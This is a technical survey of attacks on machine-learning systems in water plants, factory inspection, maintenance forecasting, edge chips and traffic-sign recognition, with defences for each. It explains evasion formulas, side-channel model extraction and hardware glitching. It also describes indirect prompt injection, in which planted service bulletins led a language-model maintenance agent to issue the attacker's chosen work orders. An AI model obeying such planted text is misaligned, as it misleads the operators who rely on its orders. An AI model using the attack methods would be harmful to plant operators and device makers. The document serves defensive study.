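**Checks based on physical laws** use known relationships instead of learned ones. Water that enters a tank and doesn't leave must raise the level. If $\Delta L$ is the change in level, $q_{\text{in}}$ and $q_{\text{out}}$ are the flows, and $\alpha$ converts flow into height for that tank, the check raises an alarm when

$$\left|\,\Delta L - \alpha\,(q_{\text{in}} - q_{\text{out}})\,\right| > \epsilon$$

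*Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (2018) describes a check of this kind for each SWaT tank. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) shows one detecting a recorded attack, in which the attacker lowered a tank's level reading by a millimetre a second while the flow meters showed the tank filling. A second rule, that water should flow only when its pump is on, exposed an attack in which an attacker turned off a pump and the standby pump took over. A detector can also compare sensors of different kinds. *Quantifying Attacker Capability Via Model Checking Multiple Properties (Extended Version)* (2018) gives the example of a SWaT tank whose level and pressure readings must agree, because deeper water presses harder on the bottom.

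A check based on conservation of mass needs a tolerance $\epsilon$ to allow for leaks and imprecise meters. An attacker can exploit this tolerance, though not odd gaps like those they might find in a neural network. If the check ignores mismatches of up to a millimetre a minute, a patient attacker can build up a hidden error of 60 millimetres in an hour. Adding up the mismatches over time would catch this, but a slightly faulty flow meter would eventually set off the same alarm.

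**Better learned detectors** can make concealment harder, for example by looking for readings that match the expected values too closely. *Topology-Transferable Detection of Deep-Learning False Data Injection Attacks Through Residual-Energy Separation* (2026), a study of power grids, notes that neural networks tend to remove normal sensor noise when they fake readings. The water attacks left a similar trace. Zizzo and colleagues' prediction method makes the error on a falsified sensor exactly zero, and in one WADI attack the black-box method brought the average error close to zero. An alarm for unusually small errors might catch both until attackers learn to add noise.

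A second detector of a different type may also help. *Attack Detection using Time Series Foundation Models* (Anand, Nguyen and Pappas, 2026) adds one based on TimesFM, a general forecasting model from Google that needs no training on the system it monitors. It caught attacks designed to evade the first detector. When the attacker tried to evade both, the damage they could do to the operator's estimate of the system fell by a factor of 91. That figure comes from ten trials on a simulated weight on a spring, so a water plant might give a very different result.

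*Fortifying Time Series* (Liu, Alpcan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that guarantees a limit on how much a bounded change to the readings can affect the detector's decision. The method adds random noise to the readings many times and uses a percentile of the resulting scores. It allows for readings that arrive slightly early or late. But an intruder who controls a sensor can replace its reading entirely, and the guarantee may not cover a change that large. The researchers didn't test the method on SWaT or WADI.

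**Separate sensor wiring** puts a second level sensor on its own cable to the control room, bypassing the PLC and its network. An intruder in the network can then falsify the first reading but not the second. A second sensor on the same network cable would be much less useful, because an intruder could reach both. Chebolu and colleagues prove that adding an independent check can never lower $\Gamma$, so it can't make the attacker's task easier by their measure. It may still leave gaps. In their test on crop data, six combinations of data sources had harmful blind spots. Checking fertiliser use directly reduced these to two, and also checking the planted area removed both.

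**Software limits** can block dangerous commands. *Towards Systematically Deriving Defence Mechanisms from Functional Requirements of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) proposes a limit for SWaT that keeps a tank's inlet valve from opening when the level sensor reads high. The limit would stop an intruder who can only send commands. It would also work against an intruder who falsifies only the reports to the detector, because the PLC still receives the true level. It would fail if the intruder falsified the level before it reached the PLC.

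**Hard-wired shut-offs** don't use the network or any software, so they work even if every reading on the operator's screen is false. A float switch near the top of a tank can cut power to the inlet pump when the water lifts it, and another near the bottom can stop the outlet pump before it runs dry. The switches need regular testing, because a stuck float gives no sign of the fault until the tank overflows. An attacker can also trip the upper switch by overfilling the tank, which interrupts the supply but doesn't cause a flood.

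Each shut-off protects only against the danger its designer had in mind. A float switch won't stop an overdose of a treatment chemical, since the tank can still be at a normal level. Preventing an overdose takes a separate limit, such as a dosing pump too small to deliver a dangerous amount even when it runs nonstop.

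## Factories: false inspection results and maintenance forecasts

The detector in a water plant only warns the operators, but factories also use models whose outputs change production directly. A camera model accepts or rejects each part, and a forecasting model estimates how long a machine will keep working, which determines when the factory stops it for service. *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (Chigullapally, Vittala and colleagues, 2026) describes a camera system that looks for cracks and misaligned parts in disposable lighters, and a model that predicts breakdowns of industrial presses up to a month ahead.

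### What an attacker gains from a wrong inspection

A missed defect lets a faulty part into the product. A dishonest supplier might want that to get paid for bad parts, and a saboteur might want the product to fail later. The harm depends on the part. *An Integrated and Robust Vision System* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for inspecting screw threads, where a small crack or burr can cause loosening, a leaking seal or a mechanical breakdown.

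A false reject sends a good part to scrap. *A Multi-Dimensional Vision-Based System for External Thread Defect Detection* warns that many false rejects delay production and waste material. An extortionist or a competitor might want to cause these losses.

False rejects are probably easier to cause than false passes. Like the water-plant detectors, many inspection models learn only from normal examples, so they give a high anomaly score to anything that looks different. A smudge may be enough to get a part rejected. Hiding a scratch with a printed mark is harder, because the mark looks different too.

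Changes to a part's surroundings can also mislead the model. In a test described in *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026), replacing the plain backgrounds of inspection photographs with random textures lowered detection scores by 1.7 to 16 percentage points, even though no attacker chose the textures. A deliberate change to the lighting might have a similar effect. An attacker could also tamper with the camera lens, which would affect the images of every part inspected. In *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), a printed sticker on a lens made a classifier mistake a keyboard for a computer mouse from most angles, although the test did not use an inspection camera.

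An attacker's last opportunity comes after the camera has taken the picture. In *Visual security defense for industrial inspection based on computer vision*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) hid changes in an image's transparency layer, which some file formats store alongside the colours. A person sees the colours blended with a background, but a model may process the file differently and so receive a different picture. Jiang and colleagues built a statistical detector for such files. A simpler defence may be for the factory's software to reject any image that isn't fully opaque, since an inspection camera doesn't need to record transparency.

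### Digital attacks on defect detectors

Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues (2025), in *PatchGuard*, attacked ten existing detectors using MVTec AD, a standard collection of photographs of good and defective products. They used the usual small gradient steps, aimed at each image's anomaly score $S(x)$:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + y\,\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x S(x_t)\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size, and $y$ is $+1$ for a good part and $-1$ for a defective one. Good parts therefore look worse at each step and defective parts look better. The researchers ran 1,000 steps and kept every colour value within 8/255 of the original, about 3% of the full range.

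The results are AUROC scores. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a random defective part a higher score than a random good one, so guessing would give 50%.

| Detector | AUROC, ordinary images | AUROC, attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 99.1% | 3.9% |
| GLASS | 99.9% | 6.7% |
| PatchCore, trained on attacked images | 92.3% | 14.3% |
| GLASS, trained on attacked images | 84.2% | 26.7% |
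| PatchGuard, the researchers' own detector | 88.1% | 71.1% |

None of the ten existing detectors scored above 14% under attack. A score of 3.9% means that in about 96% of pairs of one good and one defective part, the detector rated the good part as more suspicious.

The attack's success rate on a production line would depend on the score at which the factory rejects a part, so this result doesn't measure it. The test also altered images of both good and defective parts, whereas a supplier hiding bad parts would only need to alter images of the defective ones. The attack was white-box and purely digital. An attacker might copy the model from the device that runs it, but would still need a way to alter the images.

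A printed adversarial pattern would be easier to use on a factory part than on a road sign in one respect, because an inspection camera usually sees every part from the same distance under the same lamps. But researchers do not seem to have published a test of such a pattern on a part passing a production camera.

Training on attacked images helps these detectors less than it helps ordinary classifiers, because the training set contains no defects to attack. Nafez and colleagues therefore made artificial defects by distorting a small patch in photographs of good parts, and trained PatchGuard on attacked versions of both the original and the distorted photographs. PatchGuard is much harder to fool but clearly worse on ordinary images, so a factory that has never seen an attack might reasonably choose not to use it.

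The protection may also depend on the product, so a good average may not apply to a manufacturer's own parts. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) reports that a different hardened detector scored nearly 100% on both leather and hazelnuts without an attack. Under attack, it still scored 99.9% on leather but only 54% on hazelnuts.

### Forecasts of a machine's remaining life

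A machine's remaining useful life is the time left before it can no longer do its job. *Multi-Agent System-driven Digital Twins for predictive maintenance* (2026) describes how forecasts of remaining useful life can replace servicing at fixed intervals. The factory then avoids replacing parts that would last months longer, but a false forecast can change when a machine is serviced.

Mode and Hoque (2020), in *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Based Prognostics (Extended Version)*, were early to test attacks on maintenance forecasts. They trained three kinds of neural network on NASA's simulated data for aircraft turbofan engines to predict remaining life from sequences of sensor readings. Without an attack, the networks' root-mean-square errors on 37 engines were between 5.8 and 7.9. A one-step attack raised these errors by 194% to 234%. Repeating smaller steps 100 times raised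 them by 394% to 451%, to roughly 31 to 39.

For one engine, the repeated attack cut the forecast from 132 hours to 78. For another, it kept one network's forecast almost constant for the first 129 cycles of operation, so the engine didn't seem to be wearing out. The paper's numerical example of an over-long forecast is less useful, because it mixes up different engines and its percentages don't match its figures.

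In a transfer attack, changes designed on one network also raised another's error from 5.8 to 24.1. However, the changes may not have been small. They went up to 0.3 on normalised readings, which is 30% of a sensor's range if those readings ran from 0 to 1, as is common.

Newer work suggests that the weakness remains. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) used the same simulated NASA engine data to test an attack that adds one fixed pattern to every window of readings. The attacker calculates the pattern once and can then apply it in real time. The attack moved forecasts by 65.3 cycles on average and caused false alarms in 70% of cases where the engine was healthy.

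### A service too late and a needless stop

Suppose a press will fail in 40 days, and the factory services it once the model forecasts 10 days until failure. With accurate forecasts, the factory would service it on day 30. If an attacker adds 15 days to every forecast, the model shows 25 days left on day 30 and would not show 10 until day 45, so the press fails on day 40 before it is serviced.

If the true remaining life is $R$, the safety margin is $m$ and the attacker adds $b$, the service falls on day

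$$t = R - m + b$$

which is after the failure whenever $b > m$. The attacker doesn't need an absurd forecast, only an error larger than the margin. A wider margin makes the attack harder, but the factory then services every machine earlier.

If the attacker subtracts 30 days instead, the model shows 10 days left on the first day, so the factory stops a press that could have run for another 40 days. If the service takes eight hours and the line makes 500 parts an hour, the factory loses 4,000 parts. After a few such stops, the staff may also start to ignore the forecasts, even correct ones.

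Arunkumar and colleagues assume that a missed failure costs $50,000 and an unnecessary service costs $200, a ratio of 250 to 1. The $200 figure looks low for a machine that halts a whole line when it is stopped for service.

### Evidence from a working factory

Very little of the evidence comes from working factories. *Machine Beats Machine* (2022) is based on inspection at a Philips shaver factory in the Netherlands, but its attack was digital. Even without an attack, the models' accuracy outside the laboratory is uncertain. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025) shows that detectors that are nearly perfect on MVTec AD fail on images from more realistic collections.

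A rare exception is a study at a Greek fibre factory. Bezyrgiannidis, Polymeropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Vulnerabilities*, made five physical changes to one fan motor during planned stops, then recorded its vibration, speed, temperature and current. They gave the data to models that diagnose faults instead of forecasting remaining life. The most accurate of these models responded as follows:

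| Change | Most common diagnosis | Was it wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Vibration sensor moved slightly | Normal (50%), cracked support (36%) | The second is a false alarm |
| Motor bolt loosened | Cracked support (67%) | Wrong fault, though the mounting was unsound |
| New bearing fitted badly on a worn shaft | Normal (69%) | Yes, it missed a real problem |
| Bearing cap loosened | Bearing fault (61%) | Arguably not |
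| Magnet stuck to the fan wheel | Unbalanced wheel (89%) | No, the magnet did unbalance it |

Bezyrgiannidis and colleagues treat all five changes as attacks that confuse the model, but some of the model's answers would have sent a mechanic to the right place. The badly fitted bearing is the worrying case. The researchers chose the changes because they resemble ordinary maintenance mistakes, and did not optimise them to fool the model. Retraining the last stage of the model on labelled examples of the same five changes brought its accuracy to 96.5%. The retraining may not help with other kinds of change or other motors.

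### Delay and repetition

A sorting arm may act as quickly as a car's brakes, but a part it wrongly accepts must still go through assembly, perhaps a final test, and delivery before it can hurt anyone. A maintenance forecast usually becomes a work order that a manager schedules days ahead. Someone could notice the error at any of these steps.

The same inspection error may repeat thousands of times before anyone notices. Suppose a line makes 2,000 parts an hour, 1% of them defective, and a sticker on the lens makes the camera miss nine in ten defective parts. It then passes 18 defective parts an hour, or 144 in an eight-hour shift. If nobody notices for a month, the factory may have to recall everything it shipped that month.

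Some companies are also removing people from the process. Arunkumar and colleagues describe maintenance agents, in which a language model reads the forecast, looks up the procedure and issues the work order. An attacker can manipulate such an agent by planting instructions in a document it reads, such as a service bulletin. This is called indirect prompt injection. In tests with Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, planted passages led the model to assign the attacker's chosen level of urgency 29% of the time, even with a defensive prompt. Without any attack, the model chose the wrong urgency in 41% of cases.

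A fixed rule outside the language model can catch maintenance orders that don't match the forecast. In one example, the sensor data put an engine's remaining life between 42 and 98 cycles, for which the rule requires an inspection. A planted bulletin caused the model to order immediate maintenance while reporting the forecast correctly. Checking the forecast alone would have found nothing wrong, but comparing the order with the rule revealed the error. The rule doesn't cover details such as part numbers, and it fails if the attacker has falsified the sensor data.

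### Checks on the production line

**Reference parts** are parts with known defects that staff send past the camera at intervals. If the camera accepts one, staff stop the line and look for the cause. This check should reveal a sticker on the lens or a change in the lighting, because both affect every picture. The check won't reveal a mark that an attacker has put on a few chosen parts. An intruder who alters image files might also learn to recognise the reference parts and leave their pictures unaltered, so staff should vary the parts and the timing.

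A second measurement is a stronger check if it doesn't use a camera. Fu and colleagues describe older ways of checking threads, including calipers and gauges that screw onto the part. Altering an image can't make a badly cut thread fit a gauge. But gauges are slow, depend on the operator's skill and can miss very small flaws, so a factory may want to reserve them for parts whose failure could injure someone.

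Hand sampling works well against errors that affect many parts. If a fraction $p$ of the accepted parts is defective, the chance of finding at least one in a random sample of $n$ is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

provided that the person checking them recognises every defect. With 1% defective, a sample of 50 finds one about 39% of the time, and a sample of 300 about 95% of the time. If an attacker gets only one bad part in a thousand through, the larger sample finds one just 26% of the time. Staff should sample the reject bin as well, since false rejects never appear among the accepted parts.

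Signing sensor data protects it on its way to the model. The camera or sensor uses a secret key to calculate a code from each reading, and the receiving computer checks that the code matches. Changing a single pixel breaks the match, and including a time or serial number prevents an attacker from replaying old data. Signing can't reveal a sticker on the lens or a loosened vibration sensor, because the device then signs a misleading reading. ISA, a professional body for automation engineers, also recommends putting inspection cameras and their computers on a separate network without direct internet access, and logging every request to the model.

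Unlike single pictures, forecasts can be checked against earlier ones. Without a repair, a machine's remaining life shouldn't rise, and it should normally fall by no more than one cycle per cycle of use. Arunkumar and colleagues compare each forecast with the machine's recent ones and send implausible jumps to a human planner. Against the fixed pattern, this cut false alarms on healthy engines from 70% to 0.6%, while sending 2.7% of ordinary forecasts to the planner. An attacker can still shift the forecast a little at a time, because each accepted value becomes part of the history used for comparison. A sudden drop may also be real, for example after a collision, so the planner should have someone look at the machine before dismissing the forecast.

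A fixed service limit applies whatever the model predicts, so the forecast can bring a service forward but can't delay it past the limit. Suppose the factory allows at most 90 days between services, and the press in the earlier example was last serviced 55 days before the attack began. The press now stops for service on day 35, five days before it would have failed. The count of days or running hours must come from a source the attacker can't reach, such as a mechanical hour meter. The limit doesn't prevent needless stops, and a machine that wears unusually fast can still fail before reaching it.

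## Edge chips: models copied from the hardware that runs them

A factory that buys an inspection camera with a built-in model also gets a copy of the model. The weights are stored in the camera, and its chip uses them to inspect each part that passes. The maker may have spent years collecting photographs of defects to train the model, but anyone who owns the camera can open it up and run the model as often as they like.

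### Querying, reading and measuring

An attacker can query the device, read its files or memory, or measure the chip's electromagnetic emissions while it calculates.

Querying means showing the device many inputs, recording its answers and training a new model on both. A cloud service can count each customer's queries, but the owner of a camera can point it at a screen for 24 hours and, at ten pictures a second, have it label 864,000 pictures. The copy may agree with the original on most similar pictures, even though the two models' weights are quite different.

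For some networks, an attacker can calculate equivalent weights from the outputs. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose a network computes $3\max(0,\,2x-1)$. Its output stays at zero until $x$ reaches 0.5, then rises by 6 for each unit of $x$. An attacker who finds that corner and slope can write $6\max(0,\,x-0.5)$, which gives the same output for every input. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) explains that such attacks work on small or simple networks and typically need 64-bit numbers. Edge devices often use 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, and the rounding makes the output rise in steps instead of a straight line, so the corner is harder to find.

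An attacker who reads the model files gets an exact copy of the model, and needs no machine learning to do so if the maker left the files unencrypted. Encryption makes this harder, but the device still has to decrypt the weights before using them, so the attacker looks for the key or for the decrypted weights in memory.

Measuring emissions can work even if the software has no flaws and the attacker can't read the memory. Some headlines about it are impressive partly because people confuse a model's structure with its weights. The structure is the types and sizes of the model's layers and how they connect, while the weights are the numbers in those layers that are set by training. Two cameras could run models with the same structure but recognise completely different things because their weights differ.

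### How layers show up in a chip's emissions

Electric currents in a chip produce a weak electromagnetic field that changes with the chip's activity. Xiao, Feng and colleagues, in *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, describe this for graphics processors (GPUs), whose memory clocks and voltage regulators emit signals continuously. Running a neural network changes the strength of those signals:

$$s_{\text{EM}}(t) = s_{\text{carrier}}(t)\cdot s_{\text{DNN}}(t)$$

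Here $s_{\text{carrier}}$ is the signal the hardware emits anyway, and $s_{\text{DNN}}$ is the pattern of activity the network causes, mainly by reading and writing memory. The first signal carries the second as an AM radio wave carries speech. A convolutional layer repeats one small calculation across an image, so its signal has a regular rhythm. A pooling layer, which shrinks the image, leaves a different pattern. A larger layer usually takes longer and moves more data.

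A layer's signal also depends on the layers before it. *TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) compared two small networks with identical pooling layers. The layer before the pooling layer had 8 filters in the first network and 32 in the second, so the second network's pooling layer had four times as many channels to process, and its signal looked very different. A fixed catalogue of layer signals would therefore need an entry for every layer after every possible combination of earlier layers.

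The researchers targeted Google's Edge TPU, a low-power chip for running neural networks. They considered 5,528 possible configurations for a layer, so two layers have about 31 million combinations. To avoid testing them all, they identified the layers in order. An attacker who identifies the first layer before trying the second has only 11,056 candidates to test.

For each candidate $c$, they ran their own network with that layer on the same kind of chip and recorded the signal $T_c$. They then looked for the closest match in the target's signal:

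$$(\hat{c},\hat{y})=\arg\max_{c,\,y}\;\operatorname{corr}(T_c,\,V_y)$$

$V_y$ is the stretch of the target's signal that starts at time $y$. The best match gives both the layer's configuration and the moment it starts. The attacker then includes that layer in every candidate for the next one, and repeats the process until the recording ends.

### What TPUXtract recovered

Kurian and colleagues tested 18 public networks with 28 to 242 layers. On average, they got 99.91% of the layer settings right, and they made no errors on 14 of the networks. The mistakes were small. In one case, they inferred 963 nodes for a layer that had 965.

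In NC State's announcement, *Researchers Demonstrate New Technique for Stealing AI Models*, Kurian says the team "effectively made a copy of the AI model". That is too strong, because the attack does not recover the weights, according to the paper. An attacker with only the structure would still have to train the network.

Even the recovered structure had some gaps. Many networks contain shortcuts that carry a layer's output past the next few layers. The attack can detect where a shortcut rejoins the network, but not always where it begins. For one type of shortcut, the attacker can find the starting point by setting some of the target's weights to zero. On a real product, that would require a further attack. This method doesn't work for another type, so the researchers assumed that the attacker would guess correctly. A wrong guess did not stop the attack from identifying later layers.

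An attacker may be able to recover a model's structure without touching the device. Xiao and colleagues used an antenna small enough to hide in a backpack and recovered structures from up to six metres away, including through walls. They identified the layers with 97.6% accuracy and the layers' settings with 94.0%. They tested five powerful consumer graphics cards, so the range could be quite different for a small camera chip. Emissions can also expose the user's data. In *Leaking at the Edge*, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues used them to recover inputs from an Edge TPU.

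### What BarraCUDA recovered

Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023), in *BarraCUDA*, went after the weights. They attacked two of Nvidia's Jetson boards, which are small computers for robots, cameras and similar devices. A chip can't add up thousands of products in one step, so it keeps a running sum:

$$s_j = s_{j-1} + w_j x_j$$

If the attacker knows the input $x_j$ and the previous sum $s_{j-1}$, the weight $w_j$ is the only unknown. For each plausible weight, the attacker calculates how many bits of the stored sum would flip, then checks which weight's predictions best match the signal measured over many runs.

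For example, suppose the running sum is 12, or 01100 in binary, and the weight is either 1 or 2. With an input of 3, a weight of 1 makes the new sum 15 (01111), which flips two bits, and a weight of 2 makes it 18 (10010), which flips four. With an input of 5, a weight of 1 gives 17 (10001), which flips four bits, and a weight of 2 gives 22 (10110), which flips three. If the signal is stronger with the input of 5, a weight of 1 fits better. In practice, other activity on the chip almost hides this difference, so the researchers needed up to 20 million recordings.

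The two attacks compare as follows:

| | Kurian and colleagues | Horvath and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Google Edge TPU | Nvidia Jetson Nano and Jetson Orin Nano |
| Recovered | Structure of 18 networks | 9,564 weights and biases from two layers on the Nano; 316 weights from one layer on the Orin Nano |
| Not recovered | Weights | Structure, which the attacker must already know, and all later layers |
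| Access | Remove the cooling parts, place a probe over the chip and run other models on the same setup | Remove the heat sink, place a probe near the chip and study an identical device first |
| Equipment | Motorised probe station, oscilloscope and a device that detects signal patterns | Probe, fast oscilloscope and a graphics card for the analysis |
| Time | About three hours per layer, or 30 days for the largest network | About 12 days of recording and preparation on the Nano and two on the Orin Nano, then five or six minutes per weight |

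The target network on the Jetson boards has millions of weights. At six minutes per weight, one million would take more than 11 years on a single machine, although an attacker could divide the work among many machines. Horvath and colleagues say that they lacked the resources to copy the whole model, but that a well-funded company or state could do it. In later layers, the Orin Nano's chip combines four 8-bit weights at a time, which raises the number of candidates from 256 to about 4.3 billion unless the attacker can make some of the inputs zero.

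Kurian and colleagues reported their attack to Google. Nvidia acknowledged the findings of Horvath and colleagues and recommended following its guidelines on preventing physical access. This advice suits a computer in a locked cabinet, but it doesn't help a manufacturer whose attacker bought the device.

### Why the rest of the weights are harder

Horvath and colleagues expected that later layers would not need more recordings, but some of the same researchers have since found that they do. In the newer work, Qaiss and colleagues simulated an attacker who could measure the relevant signal without any noise, which is much better than a real attacker could manage. They used trained networks, whereas the 2023 experiments used random weights.

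Even this ideal attacker needed more than 150,000 recordings to recover the exact weights of a simple network. Recovering a key from AES, a standard encryption method, took fewer than ten recordings in the same setting.

The attack works less well on a neural network's later layers, partly because the network discards information as it goes. An inspection model reduces thousands of different photographs to "good" or "defective", so the numbers in its later layers vary less from one picture to the next, and the attack depends on that variation. Feeding the network realistic pictures instead of random noise helps, because they produce more varied activity in those layers.

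Rounding is another obstacle. In a common 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers between 8 and 16 are about 0.008 apart. If the running sum is 8, adding 0.001 or 0.003 leaves it at 8. Two different weights can then produce identical signals, which even a better probe can't tell apart.

But a thief may not need exact weights. Qaiss and colleagues found that making a copy about as accurate as the original took far fewer recordings. They needed 5,000 for an eight-layer network and 20,000 for an 11-layer one, but 200,000 were not enough for a 21-layer network. A small amount of noise could multiply the number of recordings needed by 100, and with realistic noise, the first layer alone needed more than ten million. According to the paper, nobody has recovered every layer of a realistic trained model from an edge device in this way.

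### Tesla's driving computer

At the end of 2023, three researchers from TU Berlin showed how to get inside Tesla's Autopilot computer without measuring its emissions. They briefly interrupted the power to the computer's security processor while it was checking the software's signature. This made the processor accept software it should have rejected, which gave them full control of the system. The Berliner's *Berlin students hack Tesla's autopilot mode* reports that the researchers spent a few hundred euros on tools and bought the circuit board from a scrap dealer.

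*Back in the Driver's Seat* (2023), the Chaos Computer Club's summary of the researchers' talk, lists program code, user data and cryptographic keys among what the researchers could extract. One key identified that individual computer to Tesla's servers. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2024) adds that they recovered video of a driver, but that some data remained encrypted. None of this is a working copy of Tesla's driving model. Keysight, which works in hardware security testing, says that any professional laboratory could easily repeat the attack with commercial equipment, although the researchers needed months to get it working.

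The team shared the finding with Tesla. *Glitching AP4*, a later talk by Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues, reports "no new mitigations" against the attack in the newer Hardware 4 computer. They had to remove more components from the board, but then succeeded about once in 206 attempts, or roughly every six seconds, on the one chip they measured.

According to the slides, Tesla's car downloads the weights in encrypted form and decrypts them inside the neural processor's secure memory, so the readable weights never leave that memory. But another processor holds the decryption key in readable form for a time. Kühnapfel and colleagues list this key among the things an attacker can extract and warn that the weights are at risk, but they don't show a decrypted model. The chip's most important keys appear to be safe. The researchers recommend keeping keys in hardware slots wherever possible, so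 that software can use a key without reading it.

The Chaos Computer Club's *Making the Magic Leap past NVIDIA's secure bootchain* describes a flaw in the start-up code of an Nvidia chip used in Tesla's older Autopilot 2 and 2.5 computers. The code is permanent, so Tesla can't fix the flaw with an update.

Stronger protection also has a drawback for the public. Kühnapfel and colleagues point out that access to the computer lets outsiders investigate crashes, privacy violations and weaknesses in the driving model. A design that keeps competitors out may also block those investigators, unless the maker gives them another form of access.

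### What an attacker can do with a copy

Copying a model has no physical effect by itself, and the original keeps working. In most of these cases, the attacker also needs physical access to the hardware. Aussiedlerbote's *Berlin hackers take Tesla's autopilot apart* reports the TU Berlin team's view that drivers need not worry, since an attacker would have to remove the computer and put it back with extra equipment attached.

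The more direct harm is to the maker's business. Dorfmeister, Ferrarotti and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who builds a replica of a production machine and then copies the original's software and models onto it. The attacker saves the cost of collecting and labelling data and training the model. A model's structure alone is worth much less, because many products use published designs. All 18 networks in the TPUXtract test were public, for example. The weights are usually the valuable part, and they are also the hardest to recover from emissions.

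A copy can also help an attacker prepare a white-box evasion attack and test thousands of versions of it without touching the real product. If every camera of one type runs the same model, buying one may be enough to prepare an attack on all of them. Xiao and colleagues report that knowing a hidden model's structure made evasion attacks on it more effective.

How much a copied model helps an attacker depends on how closely it matches the original. Zizzo and colleagues created attacks that evaded a water-plant detector, but a detector retrained with the same design and training data caught many of them. An attacker who has recovered only a model's structure has neither its weights nor its training data. With an exact copy of the weights, an attacker could test whether an attack fools the model, but the attack may still fail against the whole product, as tests of sign recognition in cars on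 sale have shown.

An attacker who owns the camera may not need a copy of the model, because they can try a sticker on the camera directly. A copy makes it faster to search for a sticker that works, but testing on the real product is more reliable.

### What protects a cheap device

Each defence blocks some routes and leaves others open:

| Defence | Querying | Reading files or memory | Measuring emissions | Cost for a cheap device |
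|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted storage | No effect | Blocks reading the files while the key stays secret | No effect | Low if the chip has encryption circuits and a safe place for the key |
| Protected execution | No effect | Blocks reading the memory unless the attacker breaks the isolation | Little effect | A more expensive chip with enough protected memory |
| Weights tied to one chip | No effect | A copied file should not work elsewhere | Probably little effect | Extra setup for every unit |
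| Masked calculations | No effect | No effect | Hides the weights, but not necessarily the structure | At least twice as many multiplications |
| Query limits | Slow it down | No effect | Slow it down | Almost nothing, but the device must be able to wait |
| Watermark | May help to prove copying | Helps to prove copying | May help to prove copying | Extra work in training, none on the device |

Encrypted storage is the obvious first step, because without it an attacker can just copy the model file. Protected execution also protects the weights while the chip uses them, as Tesla's secure memory does. Neither measure changes the answers the device gives. The Tesla case also shows that key handling may be the weakest point.

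Dorfmeister and colleagues tie the model's weights to tiny physical differences between chips, which arise by chance during manufacture and which nobody can reproduce on purpose. A copied file should therefore not work properly on another chip, which suits their example of a cloned production machine. An attacker could still train a new model on the original machine's outputs.

Masking splits a weight into random parts, so that the chip never handles the weight itself. The chip chooses a new random number $r$ for each run and calculates

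$$wx = rx + (w-r)x$$

The chip keeps the two running sums separate. Each part looks random, so its signal no longer follows the attacker's predictions, but the chip has to do two multiplications instead of one. ReLU needs a more complicated calculation, because it can't simply be applied to each part. If the two parts of a sum are 5 and −3, the correct result is 2, but applying ReLU to each part and adding the results gives 5. Horvath and colleagues warn that the loss of speed may be unacceptable in real-time systems. In a car, for example, it could delay the recognition of a pedestrian.

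Some defences need fewer resources and still make the measurements harder. Horvath and colleagues suggest shuffling the order of the multiplications and, for 16-bit models, starting each running sum with the layer's bias, a constant that the chip normally adds at the end. The attacker then has to guess the bias and the first weight together, which raises the number of combinations from about 65,000 to 4.3 billion. Kurian and colleagues propose hiding the model's structure by adding dummy operations between layers or running other tasks at the same time, but they did not measure how well this works or how much energy it uses. A metal shield might stop an attacker with an antenna outside the room, but the device's owner can remove it.

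Query limits work better on some devices than on others. A car has to analyse many frames a second, so the maker can't ration them. A doorbell camera could probably manage with one picture a second. Collecting 20 million recordings would then take 231 days, if the attacker can't remove the limit. The limit would also cut the 864,000 pictures a day in the earlier example to 86,400, which is still a large training set.

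A watermark can help the maker identify a copied model, but it doesn't block any of the routes. The maker trains the model to give unusual answers to a secret set of inputs, then tries those inputs on a suspected copy. If there are 20 secret pictures and ten possible answers to each, random answers would all match with a probability of $10^{-20}$. A direct copy of the file keeps the watermark unless the thief retrains the model. A model trained on the device's ordinary answers may lack the watermark, because the thief is unlikely to have shown the device any of the secret pictures.

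## Traffic signs: attacks tested on cars that are on sale

A car's traffic-sign system finds signs in the camera's pictures and works out what each one means. Many cars show the result on the dashboard, usually as a speed limit, and some let cruise control adjust the speed to match. An attacker doesn't need to touch the car, because the signs stand beside public roads.

### Stickers on a stop sign

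In the best-known attack of this kind, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and made a neural network read it as a 45 mph speed limit sign (*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*). The stickers looked like ordinary graffiti, which drivers tend to ignore.

A moving camera sees a sign from constantly changing positions, so the researchers had to find one pattern that would work in all of them. In slightly simplified notation, they looked for the pattern $\delta$ that solves

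$$\min_{\delta}\;\lambda\lVert M\delta\rVert+\text{NPS}(M\delta)+\mathbb{E}_{i}\Big[J\big(f(x_i+T_i(M\delta)),\,y^*\big)\Big]$$

The mask $M$ is zero outside the stickers, so it confines the pattern to chosen parts of the sign. The first term keeps the pattern small, and the second penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce. In the third term, each $x_i$ is a picture of the sign from a different distance or angle, or in different light. $T_i$ turns and scales the pattern to match that picture, and $J$ is low when the model outputs the attacker's chosen answer $y^*$.

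If one pattern has a loss of 0.1 from three metres away and 5 from 20 metres, and another has a loss of 1 at both distances, their average losses are 2.55 and 1. The optimiser therefore selects the second pattern, even though the first is better close up. Averaging the loss in this way is expectation over transformation again, but with real photographs as well as simulated changes in brightness and position. The researchers chose where to put the stickers by first optimising a pattern over the whole sign and checking where the changes were concentrated.

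The stickers worked in every laboratory picture and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. But the researchers had built and trained the classifier themselves, and it received pictures already cropped to the sign. A car has to find the sign first, using a detector that searches the whole scene.

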